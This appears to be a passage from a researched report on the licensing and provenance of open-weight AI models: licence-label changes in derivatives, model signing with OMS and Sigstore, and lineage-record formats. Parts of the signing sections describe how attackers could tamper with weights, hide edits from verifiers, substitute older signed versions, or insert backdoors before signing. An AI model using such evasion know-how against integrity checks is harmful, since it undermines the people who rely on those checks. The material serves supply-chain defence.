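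That conclusion goes too far. The researchers found the applications by searching their code for model names, so anyone who reads the code can follow the name to StarCoder's page. An application's licence label also doesn't necessarily cover the model. A programmer who writes a tool that loads StarCoder and releases the tool's code under MIT hasn't relicensed StarCoder. But people who use the tool without reading its code get no warning from the label, and most of them will probably never see the restrictions.

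The link from dataset to model has a different weakness as evidence, because it is unsettled whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on the data. For both reasons, the 7% figure is weak evidence of how likely A's ban on surveillance is to reach B.

### When a changed label is a breach

Researchers have written rules about which licences are compatible to tell breaches from harmless changes, but the results depend heavily on the rules. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, used their own rules and found conflicts in 35.5% of 362,424 links between models and applications. The rate was 3.2% with a compatibility table from the European Union and 1.1% with one from an earlier research project.

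Much of the difference comes from AI-specific licences, which the researchers' table covers and the EU one largely does not. In 84.9% of the conflicts the researchers found, the model had such a licence and the application had a permissive one. But they note that these licences generally let an application's own code have a different licence, provided the original terms come with it. The labels alone don't show whether those terms were included. Many of the conflicts should be easy to fix, since the researchers' software could suggest a compatible licence for the application in 86.4% of them.

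Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, used a stricter rule, under which a later licence may not be more permissive than an earlier one on any of 23 terms. They found a conflict in 52% of 68,778 chains of applications, models and datasets. The rule counts some combinations of MIT and Apache 2.0 as conflicts, although developers routinely treat those combinations as harmless.

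Unlike the researchers in the other studies, Wang, Chen and colleagues also reported conflicts to the developers responsible. Of the 60 they reported, developers confirmed 11, denied nine and had not responded to the other 40. The researchers had picked popular projects with fixable problems, so these numbers can't be used as a general error rate, but they show that a flagged conflict may not be real. All 11 confirmed conflicts were between an application and a model or between a model and a dataset, and none were between a model and its parent.

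A child model can legitimately have a different licence label from its parent. The parent's licence may allow it, or the parent's owner may have given separate permission. Some licences, including DeepSeek's earlier one, let people choose a different licence if it keeps the same use restrictions. An uploader may also have put the parent's terms in a separate file, which neither Laufer and colleagues nor Han and colleagues looked for. If Henderson and Lemley are right about copyright, some uploaders who never agreed to the parent's terms may be free to drop them.

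An unchanged label does not prove compliance either. A fine-tune of an older Gemma model may keep the "gemma" label but omit the copy of the terms that Google requires. A plain Apache 2.0 label on such a model, with no other terms, is the clearest sign of a problem, because Apache 2.0 permits uses that Google's terms forbid.

### Why labels disappear or change

None of these studies asked uploaders why they left out or replaced a label, so the explanations are inferences from patterns in the data. Missing and replaced labels probably have different causes, because an uploader can leave the field blank through inattention but must act to change "gemma" to "apache-2.0".

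Convenience and poor tools are the most likely reasons for blank licence fields. Laufer and colleagues found phrases such as "automatically generated" on many derivatives' cards. These phrases appear on fine-tunes and adapters but not on merges or quantized models, and the researchers suspect that training software writes the cards. If the software does not copy the parent's licence, anyone who accepts the default card publishes a model with no licence listed. This would explain why adapters so often lack a licence label when their parents nearly always have one. It does not explain why merges lack labels even more often. Many of their parents may have no label to copy, or the uploader may not know which of several licences to enter.

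Platform design probably matters too. In *Permissive-Washing*, Jewitt and colleagues point out that GitHub is organised around files and has a long-standing convention of including one called LICENSE, whereas Hugging Face treats the licence as a field on the model card. Programmers also have software that traces the licences of the components they use, but it relies on lists of dependencies, which models don't have. The comparison is imperfect because the two sites host different kinds of work. Still, large companies employ lawyers, so ignorance is unlikely to explain why almost none of their repositories include licence texts.

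Ignorance better explains replaced labels. Han and colleagues suggest that developers who have put money and private data into a fine-tune may wrongly believe they can license the result as they like. The researchers did not test this idea, but it fits their figures, in which fine-tuners replace restrictive labels about twice as often as people who only quantize a model.

Wang, Chen and colleagues read 171 licence discussions on the pages of Hugging Face models. In 21.1% of them, someone asked what a licence allowed, compared with 3.6% of 337 discussions about software on GitHub. Just over half were about adding a missing licence. Only one concerned a conflict between licences, which suggests that few people think about inherited terms. Half of the discussions were still open when the researchers collected them, so asking a model's owner is not a reliable way to resolve a licensing problem.

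The drift towards Apache 2.0 and MIT may also arise because some developers pick a licence they know rather than study an unusual one. Laufer and colleagues counted 162 types of licence on Hugging Face, and Duan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*, argue that the lack of any standard practice leads developers into breaches.

Familiarity may also help some obligations survive. In *Don't Trust the Label*, licences that require derivatives to use the same licence, such as the GNU General Public License, survived from model to application 39.0% of the time, compared with 4.2% for AI-specific licences. Jewitt and colleagues attribute the difference to decades of use and tool support in software, but the data can't separate the effects of use from those of tool support.

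Laufer and colleagues offer another explanation, that pressure towards openness outweighs fear of enforcement. Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025) also note in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation* that developers often give licence compliance low priority, partly because enforcement is limited.

Hugging Face could learn more about why licences go missing or change by pre-filling each new derivative's model card with the parent's licence and letting the uploader edit it. If uploaders mostly leave the field blank for convenience, most of the blanks should disappear. Anyone who still changed Gemma's licence to Apache 2.0 would have seen the original first, so ignorance would be a less likely explanation.

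## How is a model signed, and why does the signature stop at the first change?

Anyone who re-uploads a model can edit its licence label, and without a digital signature, nothing in the copy reveals the edit. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a model-signing standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. But a signature covers one exact set of files, so it stops being valid once somebody fine-tunes, merges or quantizes the model.

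### How signing works

A model is usually a folder containing several weight files, a configuration file, the tokenizer and the model card. OMS puts a single signature on the whole folder. Red Hat's walk-through *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that if developers signed each file separately, people could mix files from different releases and every signature would still verify.

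The standard's main software, a library named model-signing, works as follows:

1. It computes a hash of every file in the folder, splitting very large files into pieces if necessary.
2. It writes the manifest, which pairs each file's path with its hash.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a general format for claims about software. The statement has room for other information, such as the contents of a model card.
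4. It signs the statement with the signer's secret key and wraps the statement and signature together in an envelope.
5. If the signer uses Sigstore, a public signing service, it records the event in a transparency log.
6. It adds the material that a stranger needs to check the signature, such as a public key or certificate and any log entry. It saves all this in a small separate file, by default `model.sig`, and leaves the model's own files unchanged.

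To verify a download, a user gives the software the folder, the signature file and the expected signer's identity. According to the documentation for Sigstore's library, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the software first checks the signature, then hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the signed list. Users must find the right identity themselves. For IBM's Granite models, it is an e-mail address listed in IBM's *Signature verification*.

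### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

Traditionally, a developer keeps the same secret key for years. Anyone who steals the key can sign models in the developer's name until users learn to reject it. Google, which helped build the library, doubts that the average developer wants to manage keys and replace them after a theft.

Sigstore avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an account at Google, GitHub or Microsoft, or an automated build system identifies itself. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. Users can still verify the signature years later, because the log entry shows that the signer used the key before the certificate expired. Anyone who gains access to the signer's account can sign models in the signer's name, so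 the method is only as safe as that account and Sigstore itself.

A company that watches the log can catch both thieves and its own employees misusing its identity. The log also makes it possible to discover "split-view" attacks, in which different users receive different versions of a model, but it doesn't prevent them. If someone signed two versions of A under the developer's identity, both would be in the log, and a user who checked only their own copy would accept either one. Google's argument that the log rules out these attacks is therefore too strong.

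OMS lets a company sign with its own key or certificate instead of using Sigstore. The signature file then contains no log entry, so outsiders have nothing to monitor.

### One changed weight

Suppose model A consists of three weight files and a configuration file. Its developer signs the folder, and then someone who runs a download site changes one weight in the second file. The table shows the first four of the 64 characters in each SHA-256 hash. The values are invented.

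| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights-1 | 3fa1 | 3fa1 | Match |
| weights-2 | 9c07 | e67b | No match |
| weights-3 | b84e | b84e | Match |
| config | 51d2 | 51d2 | Match |

The signature is still valid because the signature file is unchanged. However, the hash of one of the four files no longer matches, so the software rejects the whole model. The mismatch shows which file changed, but not which weight changed, by how much, or whether the change affects the model's behaviour.

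The person who made the change could try to hide it in other ways.

| What they do after changing the weight | Signature check | Comparison of hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the signature file alone | Passes | Fails |
| Write the new hash into the manifest | Fails | Would pass |
| Sign the altered folder under their own identity | Fails, because the user expects A's developer | Would pass |
| Delete the signature file | Nothing to check | Nothing to compare |

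Deleting a model's signature helps an attacker only against users who accept unsigned models. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) therefore proposes that signature-enforcing software refuse to start a model if the signature is missing or the check crashes. This rule also gives an attacker an easy way to stop the model from running, which Kliukovkin considers an acceptable tradeoff.

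Changes to other files break the signature too. Red Hat's walk-through signs one of IBM's Granite models and then deletes only its configuration file. Verification fails, although all the weights are intact.

This strictness also helps protect governance signals. By default, the library covers every file in the folder except those belonging to the version-control system Git. If A's developer includes the licence and the model card, nobody can remove the ban on surveillance from a copy of A without breaking the signature. But the developer also has to sign again after correcting a typo on the card or adding a safety warning.

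### How long it takes

Almost all the work of signing is hashing, so the time depends on the size of the model and the speed of the machine. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, the download page for an early version of the library, gives times from a single run of each test. Signing the 14 GB model Falcon-7B took 2.1 seconds on a machine with 48 virtual processors and about two minutes on a machine with two. Verification took about as long. At those rates, a 1 TB model would take two and a half minutes on the larger machine and more than two hours on the smaller one, if the disks could read the data fast enough.

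Kliukovkin measured how much time hashing adds to a download of 140 GB, roughly the size of a model with 70 billion weights. The download took 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%, whereas hashing it in a separate pass afterwards brought the total to 57 minutes, because the machine had to read everything from disk again. Kliukovkin did not time the signature check, which takes no longer for a larger model.

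Verification therefore need not take long for someone who downloads a model once. The time matters more to developers who want to sign and verify a very large model at every stage of its development. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that this is impractical on ordinary processors and proposes hashing on the graphics processors that already hold the weights. Its method also arranges the hashes in a tree, so that after a small change the software rehashes only the affected parts, although the changed model still needs a new signature.

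### Why B and E need their own signatures

B's developer fine-tuned A, which can change every weight in all three weight files. The configuration file may be unchanged, but A's signature covers the whole list, so one matching file out of four is not enough. E's developer rounded D's weights and stored them in a different format, so none of E's weight files will match D's either. Converting a model to another file format breaks the signature even if every number stays the same. B's developer cannot update A's signature, because only A's developer can produce it, and they have no reason to vouch for a model they have never seen.

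A new hash doesn't mean that the model behaves differently. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) quantized a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model with the same release of the same program on an Apple machine and on a Linux machine with a different type of processor. The two machines produced different files for three of the four quantization formats they tried. On the Apple machine, the program combined a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds slightly differently and occasionally changed a stored value to the next one available. With this shortcut switched off, the two machines produced identical files for all four formats. Switching it off changed the model's score on a text-prediction test by 0.06%, which was within the margin of error.

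A verifier that accepts files differing slightly from the expected one can miss tampering. Liu and Tsai tested statistics that might separate harmless differences from tampering. An attacker who altered weights at random could change about 0.2% of them undetected, and more if the verifier had to allow for a wider range of machines. The statistics did not detect a targeted edit to the part of the model that represents words. A hash that rejects harmless changes is therefore safer than a looser test, but it can't show that E is nearly the same as D.

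E's developer could sign E. CoSAI (the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group) asks producers in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) to sign every model they make, including fine-tuned, quantized and distilled ones. The new signature would show who published E. Liu and Tsai point out that it would not show that E is a faithful copy of D, since a dishonest developer could insert a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) and sign the result. Many people who run models on their own computers use quantized copies made by a third party, so the original developer's signature does not cover the file they run.

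Adapters are a partial exception. If B's developer had published only an adapter, A's signature would still verify on the original files that users download alongside it. The adapter would need its own signature, and neither signature would be evidence of how the model behaves with the adapter applied.

### What a valid signature establishes

A valid signature ties these exact files to an identity or key, but the user may still have the wrong model. Kliukovkin notes that any model ever signed by the same identity will pass verification, so an attacker who controls the storage could substitute an older version with a known flaw, or a different model from the same developer. To prevent this, the user has to check the expected name and version as well as the signer.

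The signer isn't necessarily the developer. The example in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 signed by NVIDIA. The signature shows that NVIDIA distributed those files, but users have to trust NVIDIA that they match the ones Meta released.

A signature does not show that a model is safe. Google states that its approach assumes nobody has compromised the infrastructure used for training. If an intruder alters A's weights before the developer signs them, the signature protects the altered weights. Intruders inserted malware into a product of the software company SolarWinds before the company signed it, so customers installed the malware with a genuine signature. The intruders did not need to steal a key, although CoSAI cites the attack as a case of leaked keys. CoSAI advises signing as soon as possible after training, and again at publication, to shorten the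 period in which an insider could tamper with the model unnoticed.

Signed files can also contain false statements, such as an Apache 2.0 label on a fine-tune of an older Gemma model. But the signer can't easily deny having released the model with that label, so the signature could help a licensor enforce the terms if the signer's identity leads to a real company or person and not to a throwaway e-mail account.

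### The claimant model

CoSAI recommends thinking of signatures in terms of a claimant model, in which a producer makes signed claims. Each user decides whether to trust the signer, then checks the signature, and only then relies on the content. If a claim turns out to be false, users trust that signer less in future. CoSAI distinguishes three types of claim.

| Type of claim | What the signer asserts | Example from the invented family |
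|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The model has this hash | A's developer signs A's manifest |
| Provenance | Someone made the model by this process from these inputs | B's developer states that B is a fine-tune of A |
| Property | The model has this property | A's developer reports A's score on a safety test |

CoSAI's examples of property claims cover things like test scores, not licence terms, but A's developer could sign the ban on surveillance in the same way. People other than the developer can also make claims. For example, a testing laboratory could sign its results for A, and a user could trust the laboratory without trusting A's developer.

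The approach works best for companies that have a reputation to lose. It is weaker against an uploader who can open a new account after each false claim. It also relies on someone discovering that a claim is false, which for a test score may mean repeating the test. CoSAI is too optimistic when it writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", because a signed statement that a model passed a test could also become evidence against a company that ran the test carelessly.

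The same paper describes three levels of maturity. At the first level, basic artifact integrity, the signature ties a model's files, treated as opaque data, to whoever signed them. At the second, signature chaining and lineage, signatures also connect a model to the models and other components it depends on. The third adds structured attestations about how developers made the model, what properties it has and whether it complies with particular rules, so that software can apply an organisation's policies automatically.

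OMS as people use it today is at the first level. The documentation for version 1.1.1 of the library, from October 2025, still describes signed model-card information as planned. All six developers in the invented family could sign their models at this level, and someone who downloaded E would learn nothing about A. At the second level, they could trace E back to A, but only at the third would they receive A's ban in a form that software could act on. CoSAI's descriptions of the two higher levels set goals but do not specify a format, so they leave open how a signed record should name a model's parents. The paper also warns that organisations at different levels will have to work together. If B's developer offers only a basic signature, D's developer cannot give a complete lineage, however good their own tools are.

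### Who signs models now

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It describes itself as the first major model hub to do this. Signed models have a badge on their pages, and users can check the signatures with the open-source library. NVIDIA signs with its own certificate and tells users to download it from NGC. An attacker who controlled NGC could replace the model, signature and certificate together, so a cautious customer would get the certificate some other way. NVIDIA has since adopted the same format for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents, according to its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*.

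IBM is the clearest example of model signing among developers who release open-weight models on Hugging Face. *IBM Granite 4.0* (Soule and Bergmann, October 2025) announced that all Granite 4 models would come with a `model.sig` file. IBM signs through Sigstore. In April 2026, its documentation still called signing an experimental feature that might change in incompatible ways.

Few others seem to have followed. The web page for *modelvet*, a small tool that checks downloaded models, describes OMS signatures as "essentially unadopted on Hugging Face". That is one programmer's impression, not a count, but there is little sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek sign the weights they publish there, though Maruseac and colleagues thank Meta staff, among others, for their work on the standard. Google's announcement of the library recommends that everyone sign their models but doesn't mention signatures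 on its own Gemma models.

Google has tried out signing on Kaggle, the model hub it owns. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a version in which authors upload a model as usual and Kaggle signs it automatically under the identity of their Kaggle account. Users then see on the model's page whether the signature is valid. The case study calls this both an integration and an experiment with a prototype, so it's unclear how many Kaggle models have a signature. Automatic signing would save uploaders effort, but a signature made at upload can't reveal changes made between training and upload.

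Hugging Face has related features but does not appear to offer OMS signing. In July 2026, its documentation listed signed commits and trusted publishers among its security features, but not model signing. A commit is a recorded set of changes to a repository. Uploaders can sign their commits with GPG, an older tool that uses long-lived keys, and Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that the site then marks those commits as verified. Signing is optional, and the signature stays in the repository's history, so people who download only the model files do not receive it.

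Trusted publishing, which Hugging Face announced in *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026), lets an automated build system upload models with a short-lived proof of identity instead of a stored password. This approach resembles Sigstore's, but Hugging Face uses the proof to decide whether to accept the upload. Trusted publishing doesn't give people who download the model a signature they can check themselves.

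## How can a signed record name a model's parents?

D's developer can sign D with existing tools, but the signature covers only D's own files. A user needs a separate lineage record to learn about B, C and A. Several existing formats can hold most of the information in such a record, though engineers disagree about how tightly the record should tie a model to its parents.

### What the record contains

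Suppose D's developer documents the merge properly. In plain words, the record might look like this, with each hash replaced by four made-up characters.

| Field | Entry for D |
|---|---|
| Child | D, version 1.0, manifest hash 77ab |
| Parents | B, version 1.0, manifest hash 2e91; C, version 1.2, manifest hash c40f |
| Type of change | Merge: average of B's and C's weights in equal parts |
| Data | None |
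| Code | Merging script, hash 5d38 |
| Terms | From A, through B and C: no surveillance, with a flow-down clause. From C: non-commercial use only |
| Signer | D's developer |
| Date | 3 December 2026 |

A signed record needs to include the parents' hashes because an uploader can rename, replace or delete a model. Suppose model B is derived from model A, and B's record lists the hash of A's manifest. If A's developer later corrected a typo on the model card, the manifest hash would change, and a search for records containing the new hash would miss B. It therefore helps to list the hashes of A's weight files too.

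The type of change matters because a licence may cover one method of derivation but not another, as with F. If the entry includes the merge proportions, anyone who has B and C can try to repeat the merge.

The record lists each term with the model it came from. If C's developer later allowed commercial use, a reader could see that this lifts one limit on D but not the other. The date shows which version of the parents' terms and which safety warnings D's developer could have seen. Since the signer writes the date, a careful reader would compare it with the entry in a transparency log.

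The record lists only D's direct parents. A reader finds A by opening B's record, so each developer has to describe only the step they carried out. If B's developer never wrote a record, D's developer should add whatever they know about A.

### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of the models, datasets and software used to make a model. Programmers use such inventories for ordinary software, mainly to find which products contain a component with a known flaw. The two main formats are SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP.

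SPDX describes things, which it calls elements, and the relationships between them. *RelationshipType* defines these relationships for version 3.0. D's developer would enter D as `descendantOf` B and C, and could use `trainedOn` to link a fine-tune such as B to its dataset. `descendantOf` covers a great-grandchild as well as a child. No relationship type means "fine-tuned from", "merged from" or "distilled from".

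A developer can get around this in two ways. One is to mention fine-tuning in a field about training, as *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* notes in its comparison of SPDX's fields with those of a Hugging Face model card. The other is to describe the merge as a build with B and C as inputs and D as the output. Software can follow the build description more easily, but people would still have to agree on names for each kind of build.

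SPDX handles licences better because it separates the licence found in a model's files from the one that the record's author concludes applies to the model. D's developer released D without terms, so there is no licence to find, but the record's author could still conclude that A's and C's terms apply. That author could be someone other than D's developer.

Software may not read this part, however. SPDX divides its fields into profiles, and a tool can conform to the AI profile without supporting the profiles for licensing, datasets or builds. Such a tool could process D's record and ignore the ban on surveillance. The SPDX AI Working Group's minimal example, which describes a sentiment classification program, includes the energy the model uses for each answer but no parent, licence or hash. A developer who copied it would have an AI bill of materials without lineage.

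These gaps are in version 3.0. In January, SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 for testing and warned that features might still change. According to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), version 3.1 updates the AI profile and raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76.

CycloneDX has a section called `pedigree` for a component's history, with a field for its ancestors. The part of D's record that names its parents could look like this:

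```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "D",
  "version": "1.0",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "77ab..." }],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "B",
        "version": "1.0",
        "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "2e91..." }]
      },
      {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "C",
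        "version": "1.2",
        "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "c40f..." }]
      }
    ],
    "notes": "Merge: average of B and C in equal parts"
  }
}
```

CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* includes an example in which a text-to-speech model descends from a model that predicts the sounds of speech. The example gives the parent's name and version, with links to its model card and to a description of how its developer made it, but no hash. If someone replaced the documents behind the links, readers could not tell.

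The type of change is again free text, so software would have to interpret a sentence to tell a merge from a distillation. CycloneDX's *Pedigree* also describes fields for patches and for the differences between two versions, which suit programmers who adapt someone else's code. These fields are less useful for model weights, where the closest equivalent to a patch is an adapter. The difference between A and B could be as large as A itself, and nobody could learn much by reading it.

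### Build records and the unified model record

A bill of materials lists what went into a model, while a build record describes the process that produced it. The best-known format for build records comes from SLSA, a framework for protecting software from tampering while developers build and distribute it. An SLSA build record lists the output files with their hashes, the type of build, the settings, the inputs the build fetched, the platform that ran the build, and the start and finish times.

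The platform, not the developer, fills in most of this, which makes it harder for a dishonest developer to leave something out. But SLSA requires only a "best effort" at a complete list of fetched inputs, even at build level 3. Its documentation gives the example of a build script that downloads a second script, which then downloads an archive. A merging script could fetch C the same way, and a platform that recorded only the first download would miss it.

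SLSA's build record has no field for licence terms, and its rules make one hard to add. Developers may define extra fields, but software should ignore any it doesn't recognise, and ignoring a field should never turn a refusal into an approval. A ban on surveillance in an extra field would break that rule, because software that ignored the field would approve D for the camera company.

Wang and colleagues traced the models built on PLIP and, in 2024, proposed the unified model record, an early machine-readable format designed specifically for models. It is a structured text file that lists a model's upstream models and its test results. Software turns it into a web page, a PDF or a diagram of the model's ancestry. A fine-tuner could reuse most of the parent's record, which would save effort and avoid errors in copying. When the paper appeared, more than 50 records were available on a public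 website.

Volunteers could write and maintain these records, as they do for many software packages. That would help with models like B, whose developer passed on nothing. But the proposal relies on a central index, rather than signatures from the models' developers, to keep the records accurate. Readers would have to trust whoever runs the index and would find it harder to hold B's developer to anything in B's record.

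### An Internet-Draft that links records by hash

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a stricter design in which each signed record contains the hash of the one before it. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif, of the London company CyberSecAI, is the only author. The draft is intended to become an IETF standard, but it is an individual submission that the IETF has not endorsed, and this version expired on 2 October 2026.

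The chain begins with the training data. The developer hashes each document, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one is left. This structure, a Merkle tree, lets the developer prove later that a particular document was in the collection without revealing the others. It does not offer a similar proof that a document was absent, which users of PLIP would have wanted. The next record covers the weights and contains the hash of the data record. Further records cover quantization, installation on a server, and each answer the model produces.

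The quantization record is the most detailed description of a parent and child in any of these formats. E's developer would have to give D's hash and signature, the quantization method, the program and its hash, and, for each layer, how far the rounded weights are from the originals. The draft recommends rejecting models with unusually large differences.

The draft doesn't define a record like this for any other kind of derivation, including merging and distillation, and it mentions fine-tuning only as an optional stage. B's developer could sign B's weights, link them to the fine-tuning data and never mention A. D has two parents, but the design links records in a single line. The draft's instructions for checking a full chain go from the server to the weights to the training data, with no step even for the quantization record.

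| Field | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX | SLSA build record | Sharif's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's hash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parents | `descendantOf` | `ancestors` | Among the fetched inputs, on a best-effort basis | Quantization only |
| Type of change | Free text, or a build with inputs and outputs | Free text | Type of build | Quantization only |
| Data and code | Relationships for both | Datasets, and a link to how the model was made | Among the fetched inputs | Hash of the training data; quantization program |
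| Terms | Licence found and licence concluded | Licence field | No field | Licences of the training data only |
| Signer and date | Creator and date; signature separate | Publisher and date; signature separate | Platform and times; signed envelope | Issuer, date and signature |

### Should the child's signature refer to the parent's?

Developers could combine these formats in different ways. Contributors to Sigstore's model-transparency project, which maintains the model-signing library, argue in a position statement on the project's issue tracker that only the bill of materials should name a model's parents. They say the child's signature should cover only the child's files, and the child's build record should not refer to the parent's build record. The child's developer may still check the parent's signature before fine-tuning.

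The part of the statement about build records is the weakest. The statement treats fine-tuning as a build and the parent model as one of its dependencies. Under SLSA, everything a build fetches counts as a dependency, and the list of dependencies is meant to help people trace a supply chain step by step. On that reading, A belongs in B's build record.

In *Relationship between resolvedDependencies and an SBOM?*, the GitHub user ralphbean asked SLSA's developers whether the build record and the software bill of materials (SBOM) should overlap, or whether SLSA deliberately leaves that to implementers. Listing a parent in both would take little work and would let software compare them. If the platform recorded that it had fetched C but the developer's SBOM omitted C, a buyer would have a reason to question the omission.

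The alternative is a hash-linked chain like Sharif's. C2PA, a standard best known for labelling the origin of photographs, works similarly. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes how a dataset's signed record can list the compressed file the dataset came from as an "ingredient". The two designs behave differently when something happens to a parent.

**Lost parents.** Suppose B's developer deletes B and its record. D's own signature still verifies under either design, but software that follows the chain cannot trace D's ancestry beyond B, and a strict policy would reject D even though D has not changed. If someone has kept a copy of B's record, the hash confirms that it is the one D's developer meant. A bill of materials that gives only B's name cannot confirm this, and a stranger might be able to upload a different model under the abandoned name. Lineage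 records are short text files, so the simplest remedy under either design is for developers to publish copies of the ancestors' records with each model.

People keep making statements, or attestations, about a model after its release, such as a laboratory's test results or a company's malware scan. Some may append each one to a single file. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean points out that if the model's signature covered this file, every addition would make the model fail verification. A chain can avoid this by linking to one fixed record instead of the whole collection. The link then leads to A's record as it stood when B's developer signed, so a reader has to look elsewhere for later warnings.

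Leaving attestations out of the signature also lets someone who re-uploads A delete an embarrassing safety result without invalidating the signature. ralphbean answers that users can set their software to require certain attestations from certain signers. That works for routine documents that users expect, but it would not alert them to the removal of a warning they had never heard of. A's developer could solve much of this problem by signing a separate list of the attestations that existed at release, which would remain valid when others were added later.

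Suppose a thief copies the key that model A's developer signs with, and the developer revokes it. Someone who checks only the signature on D, a descendant of A, will not notice, because D's developer used a different key. Software that follows the chain of records back to A will find the revoked key. It may then reject B, C, D and E, even if A's developer signed A long before the theft, unless a log entry or trusted timestamp proves when A was signed.

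Signing A's record again with a new key also causes a problem if B's and C's records include the old signature. Their developers then have to issue new records, which changes the hashes that D's record depends on, and so on down the chain. Sharif's quantization record has this problem because it copies the parent's signature. The draft's revocation instructions cover the keys that sign a model's answers but not the keys that sign weights.

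A company may build on a model that it doesn't want to reveal. In a bill of materials, it can list the parent as undisclosed. In a chain, it can publish the hash of a private record, which lets an auditor check later that the company has produced the right document. The hash hides the parent only if the parent's own record is secret, because anyone could hash a public record, such as A's, and recognise the match. Wang and colleagues planned for companies to keep private records that connect to public ones, which helps their own staff. Customers still need to know the private parent's terms, even if they never learn its name, and neither design guarantees that they will.

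Most of the benefits of a chain come from having the parent's hash in a signed document, which need not be the one used to check that D's files are intact. Sharif objects that SPDX and CycloneDX describe lineage without cryptographic verification, but ralphbean notes that a developer can put a bill of materials in the same kind of signed envelope as a model signature. The position on Sigstore's issue tracker is therefore the better default, provided that developers sign the bill of materials and include the hashes of the parents' files and records in it.

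SLSA's *Dependency Provenance*, a 2026 draft, offers a compromise. Each time an organisation brings in an outside component, its software issues a record of where the component came from, its hash and the checks it passed. The records stay separate, and a bill of materials refers to them. At the highest level, the record must also give the result of checking the component's own build record, or state that no check took place or that the supplier published no build record.

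The draft is about software packages, but D's developer could apply the same idea to B and C. Readers could then tell whether a parent came without a record or D's developer had ignored its record. Part of the argument in the statement on Sigstore's issue tracker was that SLSA had no such link between a component's build record and the product's, and that argument is now weaker.

### Omitted and false parents

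No format prevents a signer from lying. Suppose D's developer wants to sell access to D and leaves C and the limit to non-commercial use out of D's record. The signature verifies, B's hash is correct, and every field has an entry. A hash-linked chain from D through B to A would also verify, because omitting C breaks none of its links.

D's developer could also name a popular model licensed under Apache 2.0 instead of C. They could copy that model's hash from a published manifest without downloading the model. A parent's hash identifies the model the signer claims to have used, but it is not evidence that any of that model's weights went into the child.

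Records written by a build platform make lying harder but not impossible. D's developer could merge B and C on a private computer, upload the result and use the platform only to convert it to another file format. The platform would then accurately record one input, an unknown model, and the record would not mention B or C.

The parents' developers could help expose false claims. SPDX and CycloneDX both let A's developer list A's descendants, and software could accept a link only if both developers declared it. But developers rarely know who has modified their open-weight models, so this rule would reject most honest fine-tunes. It also wouldn't catch omitted parents, because C's developer may never learn that D exists. If C's developer did find out, they could sign a statement that D descends from C, and readers would have to decide which signed claim to believe.

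Honest omissions also cause problems, because an empty parent field could mean that the developer trained the model from scratch, forgot to fill in the field or preferred not to answer.

### Apache Sourcelume

Sourcelume, a project of the Apache Software Foundation, addresses that ambiguity for training data but not yet for parent models. The foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software, made it a full project in August 2026 (Apache Software Foundation, *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects*, 2026). Sourcelume adds signatures and a public registry to existing standards for describing datasets. A dataset's record covers where the data came from, who has handled it and what licence applies. In *Tiny model, full provenance*, Nierbeck and Goodyear (2026) report trying it on the DFM Mímir corpus, a large training collection from the Danish Foundation Models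 project, one dataset at a time.

In November 2026 they announced a second type of record, for models. The developer lists each dataset used to train the model, with a permanent identifier that leads to the dataset's record. The developer also gives each dataset's number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) and share of the total, and marks the disclosure as complete, partial or undisclosed.

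That last field would be just as useful for parent models. A developer who writes "complete" and leaves C out has signed a specific false statement, which is harder to excuse than leaving the field blank. A buyer can treat "undisclosed" as a reason to ask for more information or choose another model.

Sourcelume does not judge whether the claims are true. Goodyear, who chairs the project, says in the foundation's announcement that "a signed record isn't an endorsement — it's accountability." Nierbeck and Goodyear hope publishing claims in a common format will let others check and compare them, which is difficult when the information is spread over papers, model cards and PDFs.

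The model record, as described, refers to datasets and not to other models. B's record would list the data its developer used for fine-tuning but not A, so B would still need a bill of materials. The approach may work better for F, which shares no weights with its teacher, E. If F's developer published E's answers as a dataset and named E as their source, a reader could trace F back to E through the training data.

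## How should restrictions be combined and updated along a lineage?

D's sample record lists two inherited terms, the ban on surveillance and the limit to non-commercial use. Someone has to read A's and C's licences to write that entry, and read them again if the terms change. A program could do most of this work from the parents' records, because the basic rule for combining terms is simple. The hard cases are licences that contradict each other, terms that software can't interpret, and news that arrives after people have downloaded the model.

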